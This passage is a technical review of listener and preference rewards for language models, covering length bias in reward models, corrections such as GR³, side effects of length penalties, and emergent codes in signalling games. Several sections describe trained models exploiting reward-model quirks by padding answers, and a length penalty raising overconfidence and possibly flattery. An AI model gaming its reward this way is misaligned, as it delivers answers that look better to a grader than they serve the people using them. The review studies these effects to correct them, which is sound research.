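| Coder | 45.1 | 59.8 |
| Coder × Reviewer | 56.7 | 64.4 |
| Coder per token | 60.2 | 60.5 |
| Coder per token × Reviewer per token | 62.5 | 61.6 |

On HumanEval, correcting for length helped more than adding the listener, and adding the listener after that correction gained only 2.3 points. On MBPP, the listener helped more than the length correction, and combining the two was worse than using the listener alone. So the listener does more than counteract a bias toward short programs, but on some datasets much of its benefit may come from counteracting that bias.

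A successor, CodeRSA, reverses the roles by treating the user as the speaker, the request as an utterance, and the candidate programs as its possible meanings. In *Pragmatic Reasoning Improves LLM Code Generation*, Cao, Apel and colleagues (2025) sample ten programs and have the model describe what each one does. They then compare every pair of programs. For programs A and B, they measure how much higher A's probability is given the original request than given B's description. They do the same for B using A's description, and the program with the larger increase wins. A program's final score is its share of wins plus its average log probability under the request and all the descriptions, after both are put on a common scale.

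CodeRSA did better on average than Coder-Reviewer in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, and was the best of the tested methods in ten. But when Cao and colleagues repeated each comparison with five sets of samples, the advantage was statistically significant all five times in only two combinations, and never in three. CodeRSA was also slower, taking 3.16 seconds per problem in one test, against 0.42 for Coder-Reviewer.

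In the same experiments, Coder-Reviewer beat the plain Coder in nine of the 12 combinations, tied in one and lost in two. With a version of Qwen specialised for code, the Coder's choices solved 77.6 per cent of the problems in one dataset, while Coder-Reviewer's solved 69.6 per cent, which is below the 74.3 per cent expected from random choice. In another example, the request was to multiply the first even number in a list by the first odd one, and both older methods chose a program that did little more than multiply. The listener therefore doesn't always rule out a program that is too simple.

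Cao and colleagues leave out the cost of an utterance. When two programs are compared, the cost of the original request cancels, and they assume that the remaining difference, between the costs of the two programs' descriptions, is small.

### Models that judge better than they write

Reranking helps only if a model can recognise good text that it would not reliably produce on the first attempt. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) compares how well models produce and recognise good text on the same items. Its "listener" judges whether a text is adequate rather than recovering what it conveys, so the results are only indirect evidence about listener models.

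The first task used German political questions that contained a false assumption. As speakers, models had to reject the assumption. As listeners, they labelled a reply as accepting it, rejecting it or being unclear, and Sieker and Zarrieß compared these labels with people's. The second task, also in German, tested whether models could choose the word the context calls for from pairs like "a" and "the" or "all" and "both". Models either filled a gap or judged a completed sentence. In the third task, which was in English, models either supplied a colour that made a conclusion follow from some statements or judged whether a given conclusion followed.

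Sieker and Zarrieß tested 14 models, though only three on the first task. Many did better as listeners than as writers. On the word-choice task, accuracy was 56 percentage points higher as a listener for Qwen-3-14B, 39 points higher for Qwen-3-8B and 36 points higher for Mistral-7B. On the reasoning task, the gap was 25 to 48 points for Llama-8B and the Olmo-2 models.

Some of these gaps are weaker evidence than they appear, because guessing works better for a judge than for a speaker. On one set of political questions, Mistral-7B rejected the false assumption 2 per cent of the time as a speaker and labelled replies correctly just over 30 per cent of the time as a judge, but choosing among the three labels at random would be right a third of the time. In the reasoning task, a random true-or-false answer is right half the time, while a random colour would often be wrong. The word-choice task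 offers two options in both roles, so its gaps are better evidence. Many answers were also unusable because models ignored the required format. Only 5 per cent of Olmo-2-13B's answers as a speaker on the reasoning task could be scored.

A few of the stronger models showed the opposite pattern. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right word every time but were 14 and 18 points less accurate as judges. GPT-4.1 was 28 points worse as a judge on the reasoning task, while GPT-5 was at or near the maximum in both roles. Using these models to rerank their own text on such tasks would not improve the results and could make them worse.

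Reranking can help only if the judge is right on items where the writer goes wrong, which average accuracy doesn't measure. In the same set of political questions, GPT-4o's answers rejected the false assumption in 97 per cent of the items it judged correctly but in only 3 per cent of those it judged wrongly. Its judgement and its writing failed on nearly the same items, so a reranker would have had little to fix. On the word-choice task, it wrote the right word in only 64 per cent of the items it judged correctly, which left errors that a reranker could have fixed.

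## How preference reward models treat length

The listener scores described so far measure whether a reader can recover some content. Most chatbots instead learn from a *preference reward model*, which predicts which of two answers people would choose. Such a model can score chat answers, summaries or image captions, and it has a reputation for encouraging long outputs. Whether a listener reward controls length better depends partly on how well developers can now correct that tendency.

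### From choices to a score

To build a preference reward model, developers show people, or another model, two answers to the same prompt and record the choice. A network R then learns to give each answer a score. The usual formula, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the choices people made. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores. A lead of 1 point gives a probability of 0.73, and a lead of 3 points gives 0.95. R has no upper limit, unlike a listener's log score.

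A preference reward model learns to favour longer answers from the human choices it is trained on. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people find complex answers hard to evaluate and take length as a sign of thoroughness. Suppose the longer answer wins 55.7 per cent of comparisons, and the model's only input is which answer is longer. The best-fitting model then scores the longer answer higher by log(0.557/0.443), or 0.23 points.

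Real networks take in much more information than that, but they can still rely on length more heavily than the choices justify. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied reward models trained on three collections of comparisons: WebGPT (general questions, judged by people), Stack (technical questions, ranked by votes) and RLCD (dialogues in which a model wrote both the better and the worse reply). The longer answer won 55.7 per cent of the time in WebGPT, 59.6 per cent in Stack and 63.1 per cent in RLCD. Across eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between the reward model's score and length was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. WebGPT's data favoured longer answers the least, yet its reward model had the strongest correlation, so an imbalance in the data can't be the whole explanation.

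Singhal and colleagues traced reward models' bias toward length to easy examples. For most comparisons, the gap between the two answers' scores stayed near zero throughout training, which suggests that the model learned little from them. Where the gap was large, the longer answer usually scored higher, including in most cases where the model ranked the answers wrongly by a wide margin.

They also tried balancing the data by removing comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. This brought the correlation to about −0.1 on WebGPT and Stack but left it at 0.62 on RLCD. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy also fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, close to chance.

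### How training amplifies a small preference

The language model then learns to write answers with high scores, minus a penalty for drifting away from its original behaviour. If β sets the strength of that penalty and P₀ is the model before this training, the best possible result is

P(answer) ∝ P₀(answer) × exp(R(answer) / β)

If P₀ gives a short answer and a long one equal probability, and the long one scores 0.23 points higher, then at β = 1 the trained model writes the long one 55.7 per cent of the time, which only reproduces people's habits. Singhal and colleagues used a β of 0.04, which raises the odds to about 300 to 1, so the model would write the long answer 99.7 per cent of the time. They also tried tripling β, which would lower that only to 87 per cent. Actual training stops short of this optimum but shifts the model in the same direction.

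The next table shows the results for the versions of Llama-7B they trained. The second row compares only answers of similar length, to estimate how much of the rise in reward came from something other than length. For the last row, they replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded closeness to a target length and ignored content.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, before → after | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
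| Reward gain not due to length (%) | 2 | 53 | 27 |
| Wins against original model, learned reward (%) | 58 | 58 | 63 |
| Wins against original model, length reward (%) | 56 | 59 | 64 |

The length formula did about as well as the learned reward. The judges were language models imitating human annotators, and they may favour longer answers, but that doesn't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the model trained on the length formula gave answers averaging 118 tokens, which won 56 per cent of comparisons. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave longer answers, averaging 141 tokens, but these won only 48 per cent. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drift kept the trained model from padding with repetition, so it had to add description instead.

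None of the corrections worked on all three datasets. A length penalty often stopped the model from learning at all. The best result came from balancing the Stack data. After that, answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before training, and beat those from the standard method 57 per cent of the time.

### Rescaling rewards by length

Newer reward models haven't removed the problem. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B, with its step-by-step thinking mode off, on prompts from a public collection of chatbot comparisons. The training used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method, with and without the paper's own correction, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³).

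In GRPO, the language model writes several answers to the same prompt, in this case eight. The reward model scores each one, and Li and colleagues subtract the score of a reference answer. They apply the logistic function to the difference to get a number R between 0 and 1, which is the probability, under the Bradley-Terry formula, that people prefer the new answer to the reference. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each R and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

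GR³ adds one step before that normalisation:

rescaled reward = R / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

Because the formula divides the reward instead of subtracting from it, a bad answer with an R near zero gains almost nothing by being short. With a subtracted penalty, a model can raise its reward just by writing less. Li and colleagues found that subtracted penalties of every strength they tried quickly shortened answers and lowered the reward for quality. When they applied the penalty only to answers above a reward threshold, every threshold they tried still led to a lower reward than plain GRPO and shorter answers than the original model's.

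Comparing each answer with its own group allows longer answers to difficult questions. But if all eight answers double in length, their rescaled rewards stay the same, so the correction can restrain growth only by favouring the shorter answers within each group.

To choose α, Li and colleagues tested values early in training and kept the largest one that almost never penalised good answers too heavily. A value passed if a hypothetical answer with the group's highest reward and average length would score at or above the group's average rescaled reward in, for example, 99.9 per cent of cases. The chosen α was 0.33 for mathematics but only 0.00133 for chat. At the chat setting, doubling an answer from average length lowers its reward by about 0.13 per cent.

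An example with invented numbers shows how such a small penalty can matter. A group has two answers, one with 1,000 tokens and one with 2,000.

| Stage of training | Tokens | R | Rescaled reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1,000 | 0.6000 | 0.5995 |
| Early | 2,000 | 0.7000 | 0.6988 |
| Late | 1,000 | 0.9990 | 0.9981 |
| Late | 2,000 | 0.9995 | 0.9977 |

Early on, the longer answer is clearly better and keeps its lead despite the penalty. Later, both answers are far better than the reference, so their R values are nearly equal and the penalty reverses their order. As with SumOne, dividing by the spread makes a gap of 0.0004 count as much as the earlier gap of 0.1. Under plain GRPO, the same division would make the longer answer's lead of 0.0005 favour length as strongly as a large lead would, so capping R at 1 does not stop answers from growing.

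The late reversal favors the shorter answer even where people would usually choose the longer one. Before conversion, the scores behind 0.9990 and 0.9995 differ by about 0.7 points, so by the Bradley-Terry formula people would still choose the longer answer two times in three.

The change in answer length during training fits this account. Under plain GRPO, answers kept getting longer, while under GR³ they grew at first and then shrank. The next table gives results on two sets of chat questions, both scored by judge models. AlpacaEval adjusts its scores statistically for length, but Li and colleagues used Arena-Hard-Auto without such an adjustment.

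| Model | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, GR³ | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |
| Qwen3-4B, original | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, GR³ | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |

Plain GRPO also achieved most of the improvement on Arena-Hard-Auto, so the main benefit of rescaling there is avoiding the extra length. The methods differ more on AlpacaEval, where plain GRPO made the 4B model's answers almost three times as long and left its adjusted score lower than before training, while rescaling raised the score. Even with rescaling, the smaller model's answers grew by 21 per cent on Arena-Hard-Auto.

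### Reward models that mark down long answers

The reward model in that experiment, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, can also penalise length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested it and four others on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers took one correct and one incorrect solution. These "concise" solutions were of ordinary length, averaging 171 words when correct and 184 when incorrect. Llama-3.1-8B then rewrote the correct solution at greater length, to an average of 477 words.

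Each reward model scored the incorrect solution and either the concise or the verbose correct one. The table shows how often the correct solution scored higher, before and after a correction.

| Reward model | Concise (%) | Verbose (%) | Concise, corrected (%) | Verbose, corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5 | 83.7 | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 78.9 | 75.9 |
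| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 84.5 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 81.9 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 75.3 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, did no better than chance with concise solutions, so its 83.7 per cent on verbose ones reflects a preference for length rather than skill at mathematics. All four newer models did worse when the correct solution was verbose. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far. But the rewriting might have caused some of the drop by introducing errors or awkward wording.

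Fein and colleagues apply the correction inside the reward model. They average the network's internal activations for verbose solutions, subtract the average for concise ones, and treat the result as a "length direction". They remove that direction from the activations before the network computes a score. This narrowed the gap for all five models, though only from 7.5 to 5.5 points for Skywork-Llama-8B. DeBERTa fell to chance on both kinds of solution.

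The direction of the bias also depends on the text. Skywork-Llama-8B gave lower scores to the long rewrites, but its scores rose slightly with length (correlation 0.13) when a small language model wrote 64 answers to each AlpacaEval chat prompt. On GSM8K problems the correlation was only 0.02. Although 0.13 is far below the correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 in the 2023 study, Qwen3-8B's answers still doubled in length when it was trained against this reward model.

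Fein and colleagues also tested an older correction by Huang and co-authors, which estimates how reward varies with length over all prompts together and subtracts that trend. On AlpacaEval prompts, it reduced the average size of the overall correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But some questions need longer answers than others, and reranking and GRPO compare answers to the same question, so the correlation within each prompt matters more for them. The correction raised the average size of that correlation from 0.10 to 0.12, and three of the five models went from scoring longer answers higher to scoring shorter ones higher. Removing the length direction instead reduced the within-prompt average to 0.04.

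That difference affected which answers the reward model chose. When AllenAI-Llama-8B picked the best of 64 solutions to GSM8K problems, accuracy was 71.5 per cent without a correction, 67.9 with the older correction and 71.3 with the length direction removed. On AlpacaEval, however, the answers it picked with the length direction removed won only 46 per cent of length-adjusted comparisons against those it picked without a correction.

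### Side effects of a length penalty

A correction can fix length bias and still damage something else. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (*Reward Bias Substitution*, 2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO and the same Skywork-Llama reward model, subtracting 0, 0.04 or 0.08 points from the reward for each token. They repeated each run with four random seeds.

| Measure | No penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
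| Average tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The third row gives the probability that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than an incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. TriviaQA consists of factual questions that the model answers in its own words. Answers became 17 per cent shorter, while accuracy on those questions fell by 15 percentage points. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the original model's level, so the penalty, not the preference training itself, caused the damage.

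Other tests would not have detected it. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, did not change, and the model did not become significantly more likely to change its answers to agree with the user.

The shift towards confidence makes sense because this reward model already penalises hedging. Fein and colleagues found that adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer made Skywork-Llama-8B 27 percentage points less likely to score it above an incorrect one. At the highest length penalty, a ten-token hedge lowers the reward by a further 0.8 points. The size of the drop in accuracy is harder to explain. The language model might, for example, have stopped working through questions before answering.

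Lamparth and colleagues also show mathematically how such side effects arise. In a simplified case, the reward is a weighted sum of features such as length, confidence and quality, each measured in standard deviations and normally distributed in the original model's answers. If developers remove a weight w on length, the average of another feature changes by

change = −w × (its correlation with length) / β

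Suppose w and β both equal 1, and confident answers tend to be shorter, with a correlation of −0.3 between confidence and length. Removing the reward for length then raises confidence by 0.3 standard deviations. If better answers tend to be longer, with a correlation of 0.3, removing the reward also lowers quality by 0.3 standard deviations.

The effect of a correction depends on correlations in the original model's own answers, which a fixed set of test answers doesn't reveal. Lamparth and colleagues construct four starting models for which the same correction, reward and test set lead to four different outcomes, from a clean improvement to a loss of quality. Developers couldn't tell these models apart even if they knew the true quality of every test answer. They have to train the model, or at least rerank its answers, and then measure other features as well as length.

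Published work rarely does this. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on correcting reward biases and found that none had enough evidence to rule out such a shift. Twelve reported better results from a trained or reranked model but did not check the other features thoroughly enough. None measured confidence in the answers such a model wrote.

Lamparth and colleagues collected 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore also favour flattery in this setting, although the GRPO runs showed no clear increase in flattery.

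The 0.08-point penalty was also harsh. A hundred extra tokens lowered an answer's score by 8 points, which on the Bradley-Terry scale turns even odds into odds of about 3,000 to 1 against it. GR³ penalizes length much more gently and gives bad answers almost no credit for brevity, so it may do less harm. But Li and colleagues evaluated their chat models only on the two sets of chat questions, so its effects on confidence and factual accuracy in chat remain unknown.

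### The baseline for listener rewards

It is therefore fairer to compare a listener reward with the corrected preference reward than with the one that doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers. The corrected version kept that model's answers within 2 per cent of their original length on both sets of questions, and the smaller model's within 21 per cent. SumOne's summaries grew by about a quarter or more, despite a length penalty. The tasks are too different to compare these figures directly, since a summary that omits too much needs to get longer. Still, a listener reward is not automatically better at keeping text short.

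A listener score may be better at deciding how long a text should be. GR³ compares each answer with others from the same model, so its starting point is how much that model already writes. If the original answers were twice as long as readers needed, the formula would not detect the excess. A listener score can detect it when each word is penalized and the extra words no longer help the listener, provided that the listener needs roughly the same information as a human reader.

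## Two networks that invent a code when length is free

In the systems described so far, a base speaker, a limited pool of candidates or a length cost affected message length alongside the recovery score. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, removed nearly all of these other influences. They started with two neural networks that knew no language and rewarded them only when the listener identified what the speaker had seen. The networks developed a code that worked almost perfectly, and nearly every message was close to the maximum length.

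### The game and its yardsticks

The speaker sees one of 1,000 inputs, which are bare labels with no colour or shape to describe. As with words in ordinary text, some are far more common than others. The probability of the r-th most common input is proportional to 1/r, so the first comes up 13 per cent of the time and the last a thousandth as often. The speaker produces symbols from a fixed alphabet until it chooses an end marker, which counts as a symbol, or reaches the maximum length. The listener reads the whole message and gives a probability to each input. Training lowers

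loss = −log L(i | m)

where i is the input and m the message. This is the log recovery score with its sign reversed and no cost term. The only addition is a small bonus for varying the choice of symbols, which keeps the speaker exploring. Both networks learn at the same time.

Chaabouni and colleagues concentrated on a maximum message length of 30. They analysed only runs in which the listener got more than 99 per cent of the inputs right, on average 25 of the 48 runs in each setting, so the results describe only the codes that worked.

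They compared these codes with three others. The first is the optimal code, which gives the shortest messages to the most common inputs. With 40 symbols, there is one message of length 1 (the end marker alone), 39 of length 2 and 1,521 of length 3, so no input needs more than three symbols. The second is produced by random typing, which picks symbols at random until the end marker appears and rejects any message already in use. The third is the 1,000 most common words in each of several human languages. These follow Zipf's law of abbreviation, under which more common words tend to be shorter.

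The table gives average message lengths, with common inputs counting for more.

| Code | 5 symbols | 10 symbols | 40 symbols | 1,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 3.55 | 2.82 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Random typing | 7.56 | 11.27 | 21.30 | 29.67 |
| Trained networks | 26.98 | 26.73 | 29.40 | 29.98 |

English words, the nearest comparison for the 40-symbol column, averaged 3.68. Random typing also produces long messages when the alphabet is large, because the end marker rarely comes up. But with five symbols, the networks' messages were more than three times as long as random ones.

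The networks also reversed Zipf's law by giving the most common inputs the longest messages. This was statistically significant with 5, 10 and 40 symbols, though the differences could be tiny. *LazImpa* (Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux, 2020) repeated the 40-symbol game, and messages averaged 29.6 symbols with every input counted equally and 29.91 when weighted by frequency. The reversal may arise simply because common inputs dominate training, so whatever pushes messages to grow acts on them most often. Messages were very long even when all inputs were equally common.

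Many of the messages were mostly repetition. With a five-symbol alphabet, the message for the most common input contained long runs of the same symbol, like the "small small pin" that fooled the noisy listener.

### Where the length came from

The loss does not favor long messages. As with the exact listener and the pins, extra symbols don't improve the score once the listener is certain. The preference for length had to come from how the networks learn, so Chaabouni and colleagues looked at untrained networks.

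Untrained speakers showed no preference for long messages. Their messages matched random typing in length. When the alphabet is small and each message must be unique, random typing gives shorter messages to common inputs, but training overrode this tendency.

An untrained listener converts each message into 100 numbers, and the further apart two messages' numbers are, the easier it should be to learn to tell the messages apart. Chaabouni and colleagues fed several codes to 50 untrained listeners. The trained speakers' messages were the furthest apart on average. Random typing came close only with the 1,000-symbol alphabet, where its messages were nearly as long as the speakers'. Real words were not easy for these listeners to separate. The results suggest that length helps listeners tell messages apart, but the codes also differed in which symbols they used, and the test never varied length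 alone.

In an experiment by Kanwal and co-authors, which Chaabouni and colleagues cite, human speakers also preferred longer words when they took no extra effort.

Rita and colleagues found that the trained listener hardly used the extra length. They replaced one symbol at a time with a random one and checked whether the listener's answer changed. Only 11 per cent of the symbols mattered, or about 3.3 per message, and they were all at the very end. This test could miss symbols that carry the same information, since replacing either one would change nothing. Still, the result suggests that long messages help mainly while the networks are learning. In the training runs that Rita and colleagues plot, communication succeeded only once the average message had grown beyond about 25 symbols.

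Ueda and Taniguchi (2023), in *Lewis's Signaling Game as beta-VAE For Natural Word Lengths and Segments*, offer a further explanation based on counting. With 40 symbols, each extra position multiplies the number of possible messages by 39, so about 97 per cent of all messages have the full 30 symbols. They prove that training on the plain loss is equivalent to assuming in advance that every message is equally likely, which makes the maximum length by far the most likely. The bonus for variety favours long messages, because it encourages the speaker to spread its choices over the possible messages, and nearly all of those are long. The assumption can't favour them by itself, because it adds the same constant to every message's score.

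Ueda and Taniguchi replaced the assumption with a language model that learns which messages are common and penalises improbable ones, much as a base speaker does in a reranking system. Common inputs then tended to get shorter messages, without an explicit penalty for each symbol. They present this as an addition to the earlier explanation rather than a rebuttal.

### A price for each symbol

Chaabouni and colleagues then added a length cost:

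loss = −log L(i | m) + α × |m|

where |m| is the number of symbols. With 40 symbols and α at 0.5, the average length fell from 29.40 to 7.22, and common inputs now got shorter messages. With 1,000 symbols and α at 1, the code came close to the optimal one. Above that, the researchers could not get the networks to communicate at all. Even moderate penalties slowed learning, and fewer runs succeeded as α rose.

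Comparing losses suggests why a strong penalty prevents a code from forming. If the speaker sends only the end marker, the listener can do no better than guess by frequency, which gives an average loss of about 5.2, plus α for the marker. A perfect code of optimal length, drawn from 1,000 symbols, has a loss of only 1.86α, which is lower until α reaches about 6. But a perfect code with 30-symbol messages has a loss of 30α, which is higher once α exceeds about 0.18. Networks that need long messages to get started may therefore learn to send only the end marker before they find a short code that would score better.

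### A lazy speaker and an impatient listener

Rita and colleagues dealt with this by delaying the penalty. Their "lazy" speaker pays α per symbol, but α now depends on how often the pair succeeds:

α = accuracy⁴⁵ / 10

The length penalty is 0.0009 per symbol at 90 per cent accuracy and 0.064 at 99 per cent, and it never exceeds 0.1. The networks can therefore send long messages with almost no penalty until they communicate well. Even at the maximum, the penalty for thirty symbols is 3, less than the loss of 5.2 from sending no message.

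They also made the listener "impatient" by having it guess after every symbol instead of only at the end. Its loss is the average over all n positions in the message:

impatience loss = (1/n) × the sum of −log L(i | first k symbols), for k from 1 to n

The full LazImpa loss adds α × n to this. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, the listener gives the right input a probability of 0.01 until the message becomes clear and 1 from then on. The last column uses the full penalty of 0.1 per symbol.

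| Message | Plain loss | Impatience loss | Impatience loss + length cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 symbols, clear from the ninth | 0 | 3.68 | 4.68 |
| 10 symbols, clear from the second | 0 | 0.46 | 1.46 |
| 7 symbols, clear from the second | 0 | 0.66 | 1.36 |
| 3 symbols, clear from the second | 0 | 1.54 | 1.84 |

Impatience strongly rewards putting the information first. But once the message is clear, it also rewards padding, because each further correct guess lowers the average error. In this example the best length is seven symbols, although two and an end marker would be enough.

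The actual results had the same flaw. "Used" is the average number of symbols per message that changed the listener's answer when replaced. For the optimal code, it counts every symbol except the end marker.

| Code, 40 symbols | Average length | Weighted by frequency | Used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard networks | 29.6 | 29.91 | 3.33 |
| LazImpa | 5.49 | 3.78 | 2.67 |
| Human languages | 5.46 | 3.55 | – |
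| Optimal | 2.96 | 2.29 | 1.96 |

LazImpa's messages were about as long as human words, and more common inputs got shorter messages. All six runs succeeded, so the shorter messages did not make training fail. But the listener still did not use about 40 per cent of the symbols, which now came at the end of the message. Rita and colleagues do not explain these symbols, though the averaging in the impatience loss could account for at least some of them.

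The researchers also tried each change separately. With only the impatient listener, messages stopped growing at about 20 symbols and already followed Zipf's law, but they did not shrink afterwards. With only the lazy speaker, messages stayed close to 30 symbols. The standard listener relied on the last few symbols, so when the speaker began to shorten its messages, accuracy fell, which switched off the penalty.

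Rita and colleagues conclude that efficient communication needs both a lazy speaker and an impatient listener. But their result for the lazy speaker alone depends on how they scheduled the length penalty. In the 2019 experiment, a fixed penalty shortened messages even with an ordinary listener, though it made training less reliable. So an impatient listener seems to make shortening easier without being necessary for it.

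### What changes with a language model

These codes can't be tested on human listeners, because the symbols mean nothing outside the pair of networks that invented them. Language models start with human text, in which common words are already short. Galke and Raviv (2024) point out in *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* that language models learn how much to write from that text and from human feedback. They also note that longer messages take no extra "effort" for a language model, just as they take none for the networks in these games, so nothing built into the model limits length.

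The other main difference is that both networks learn together. If the speaker starts using a long string for some input, the listener can learn what it means, and the string becomes a good message. A fixed listener, such as the one that rebuilt hidden blocks for SumOne, can't adapt, so the speaker has to use language that the listener already responds to. That language may include nonsense, as it did for the speaker with the 51,000-token vocabulary.

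In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025) ran a test with both differences. A small pretrained language model summarised a passage, and a fixed listener answered a question using only the summary. The reward was the word overlap between that answer and the correct one. Without a length penalty, the summaries grew from about 50 per cent of the passage's length to more than 70 per cent. None of the main runs ended with the model copying the whole passage, which would have been the simplest way to keep the listener informed, but one preliminary run did. Training lasted only 240 steps, so the summaries might have grown further.

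A strong length penalty made the summaries lose function words such as "the" and "of", and the listener answered less accurately than before training. Penalising text to which the listener assigned low probability, instead of counting tokens, had much less of this effect.

Messages can therefore grow longer even when the language isn't invented and the listener doesn't learn, but the effect was weaker in this test than in the symbol games. It was weaker still in the picture games in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025), where a pretrained speaker rewarded only for success lengthened its messages by 7 per cent over a game.

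A speaker that starts from human language may not stay close to it. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, such as whether an answer is correct. On tasks that were new to the model, this training moved its language further from the starting point than training on examples did. Identical models trained with different random seeds also became harder for one another to understand. The paper covers reasoning tasks, not listener rewards, but a program can also compute a recovery score, and that score alone doesn't require the speaker to keep writing ordinary English.

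## Dense captions rewarded by a text-only model's answers

Stöpler and colleagues tried a question-answering reward on a small scale, and image captioners have since learned from the same kind of reward on a much larger one. In *CapRL*, Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a vision model to write "dense" captions, which record nearly everything in an image, mainly so that other vision models can learn from them. A language model that cannot see the image answers multiple-choice questions from the caption alone, and its accuracy is the reward. The researchers also trained the same captioner on ratings from two models that judge captions directly, which allows a comparison of the two kinds of reward.

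### Turning questions into a reward

The captioner was Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model with three billion parameters. For each training image, a much larger version of the same model wrote five multiple-choice questions. Some couldn't test the caption because a reader could answer them from the question itself or from general knowledge. Xing and colleagues therefore had Qwen2.5-VL-3B try each question four times with the image and without it. They kept the questions it usually got right with the image and usually got wrong without it, which left about 75,000 images. Training on 20,000 examples with rejected questions in place of the kept ones lowered the average score by 1.1 points.

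During training, the captioner writes several captions for each image, and the listener, the text-only model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, answers questions from each one. The training program shuffles the answer options every time. Without shuffling, a listener that picks the first option whenever the caption doesn't help would reward an empty caption on every question whose right answer came first. With four shuffled options, picking the first is right only one time in four.

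Shuffling replaces a steady bias with random noise, and repeated sampling reduces the noise. If a caption lets the listener answer correctly 70 per cent of the time, a reward based on one answer is either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.46. Averaging eight answers cuts the standard deviation to 0.16. Before training, the captioner averaged 40.6 on five benchmarks. After training, it averaged 47.3 with one answer per caption, 48.4 with four and 48.3 with eight. One question per image worked nearly as well as three (48.0 against 48.5).

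The captioner never sees the questions, so its caption has to cover anything they might be about. Suppose one question in 50 concerns a small detail, and the listener answers it correctly 95 per cent of the time if the caption mentions the detail and 25 per cent of the time if it has to guess. Mentioning the detail then raises the expected reward by 0.014. The 2025 reward doesn't penalize the extra words, so the only restraint on length is GRPO's usual penalty for drifting from the original model.

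Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *CapRL++*, extended the method to video and added two terms:

reward = accuracy + α × format + β × length term

The format term applies only to video and checks that timestamps are valid and in order. The length term is 1 for captions of up to 2,048 tokens, then falls linearly to 0 at 3,072. The paper doesn't give the value of β. If β were 1, each token above 2,048 would lower the reward by about 0.001, so a 20-token description of that small detail past that limit would lower the reward by more than the 0.014 it adds.

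Extra words aren't penalized below 2,048 tokens, because GRPO uses only the differences in reward between captions of the same image, and all captions under the threshold get the same length term. Unlike SumOne's penalty, this one only discourages captions from exceeding a maximum length.

### The listener against two judges

Both judge models were given the image and rated the caption from 1 to 5 for coverage, detail and accuracy. One was UnifiedReward, a ready-made reward model for images and text, and the other was Qwen2.5-VL-3B itself, prompted to give a rating.

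Xing and colleagues compared the trained captioners using Prism, a test in which a text-only model answers benchmark questions from the captions. The table shows the average over 11 benchmarks and the scores on three of them: InfoVQA (infographics), MMStar (general images) and MathVision (mathematics problems with figures).

| Captioner | Average | InfoVQA | MMStar | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
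| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, untrained | 39.9 | 40.2 | 46.4 | 22.6 |
| Trained on UnifiedReward | 38.4 | 33.6 | 45.4 | 24.5 |
| Trained with itself as judge | 42.5 | 49.3 | 47.7 | 24.1 |
| Trained on the listener reward | 48.3 | 64.8 | 55.0 | 23.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, untrained | 48.3 | 60.8 | 55.0 | 24.5 |

The listener reward made the small model perform as well as one 24 times its size. The gains were largest on infographics and charts, which contain many words and numbers that a caption can copy.

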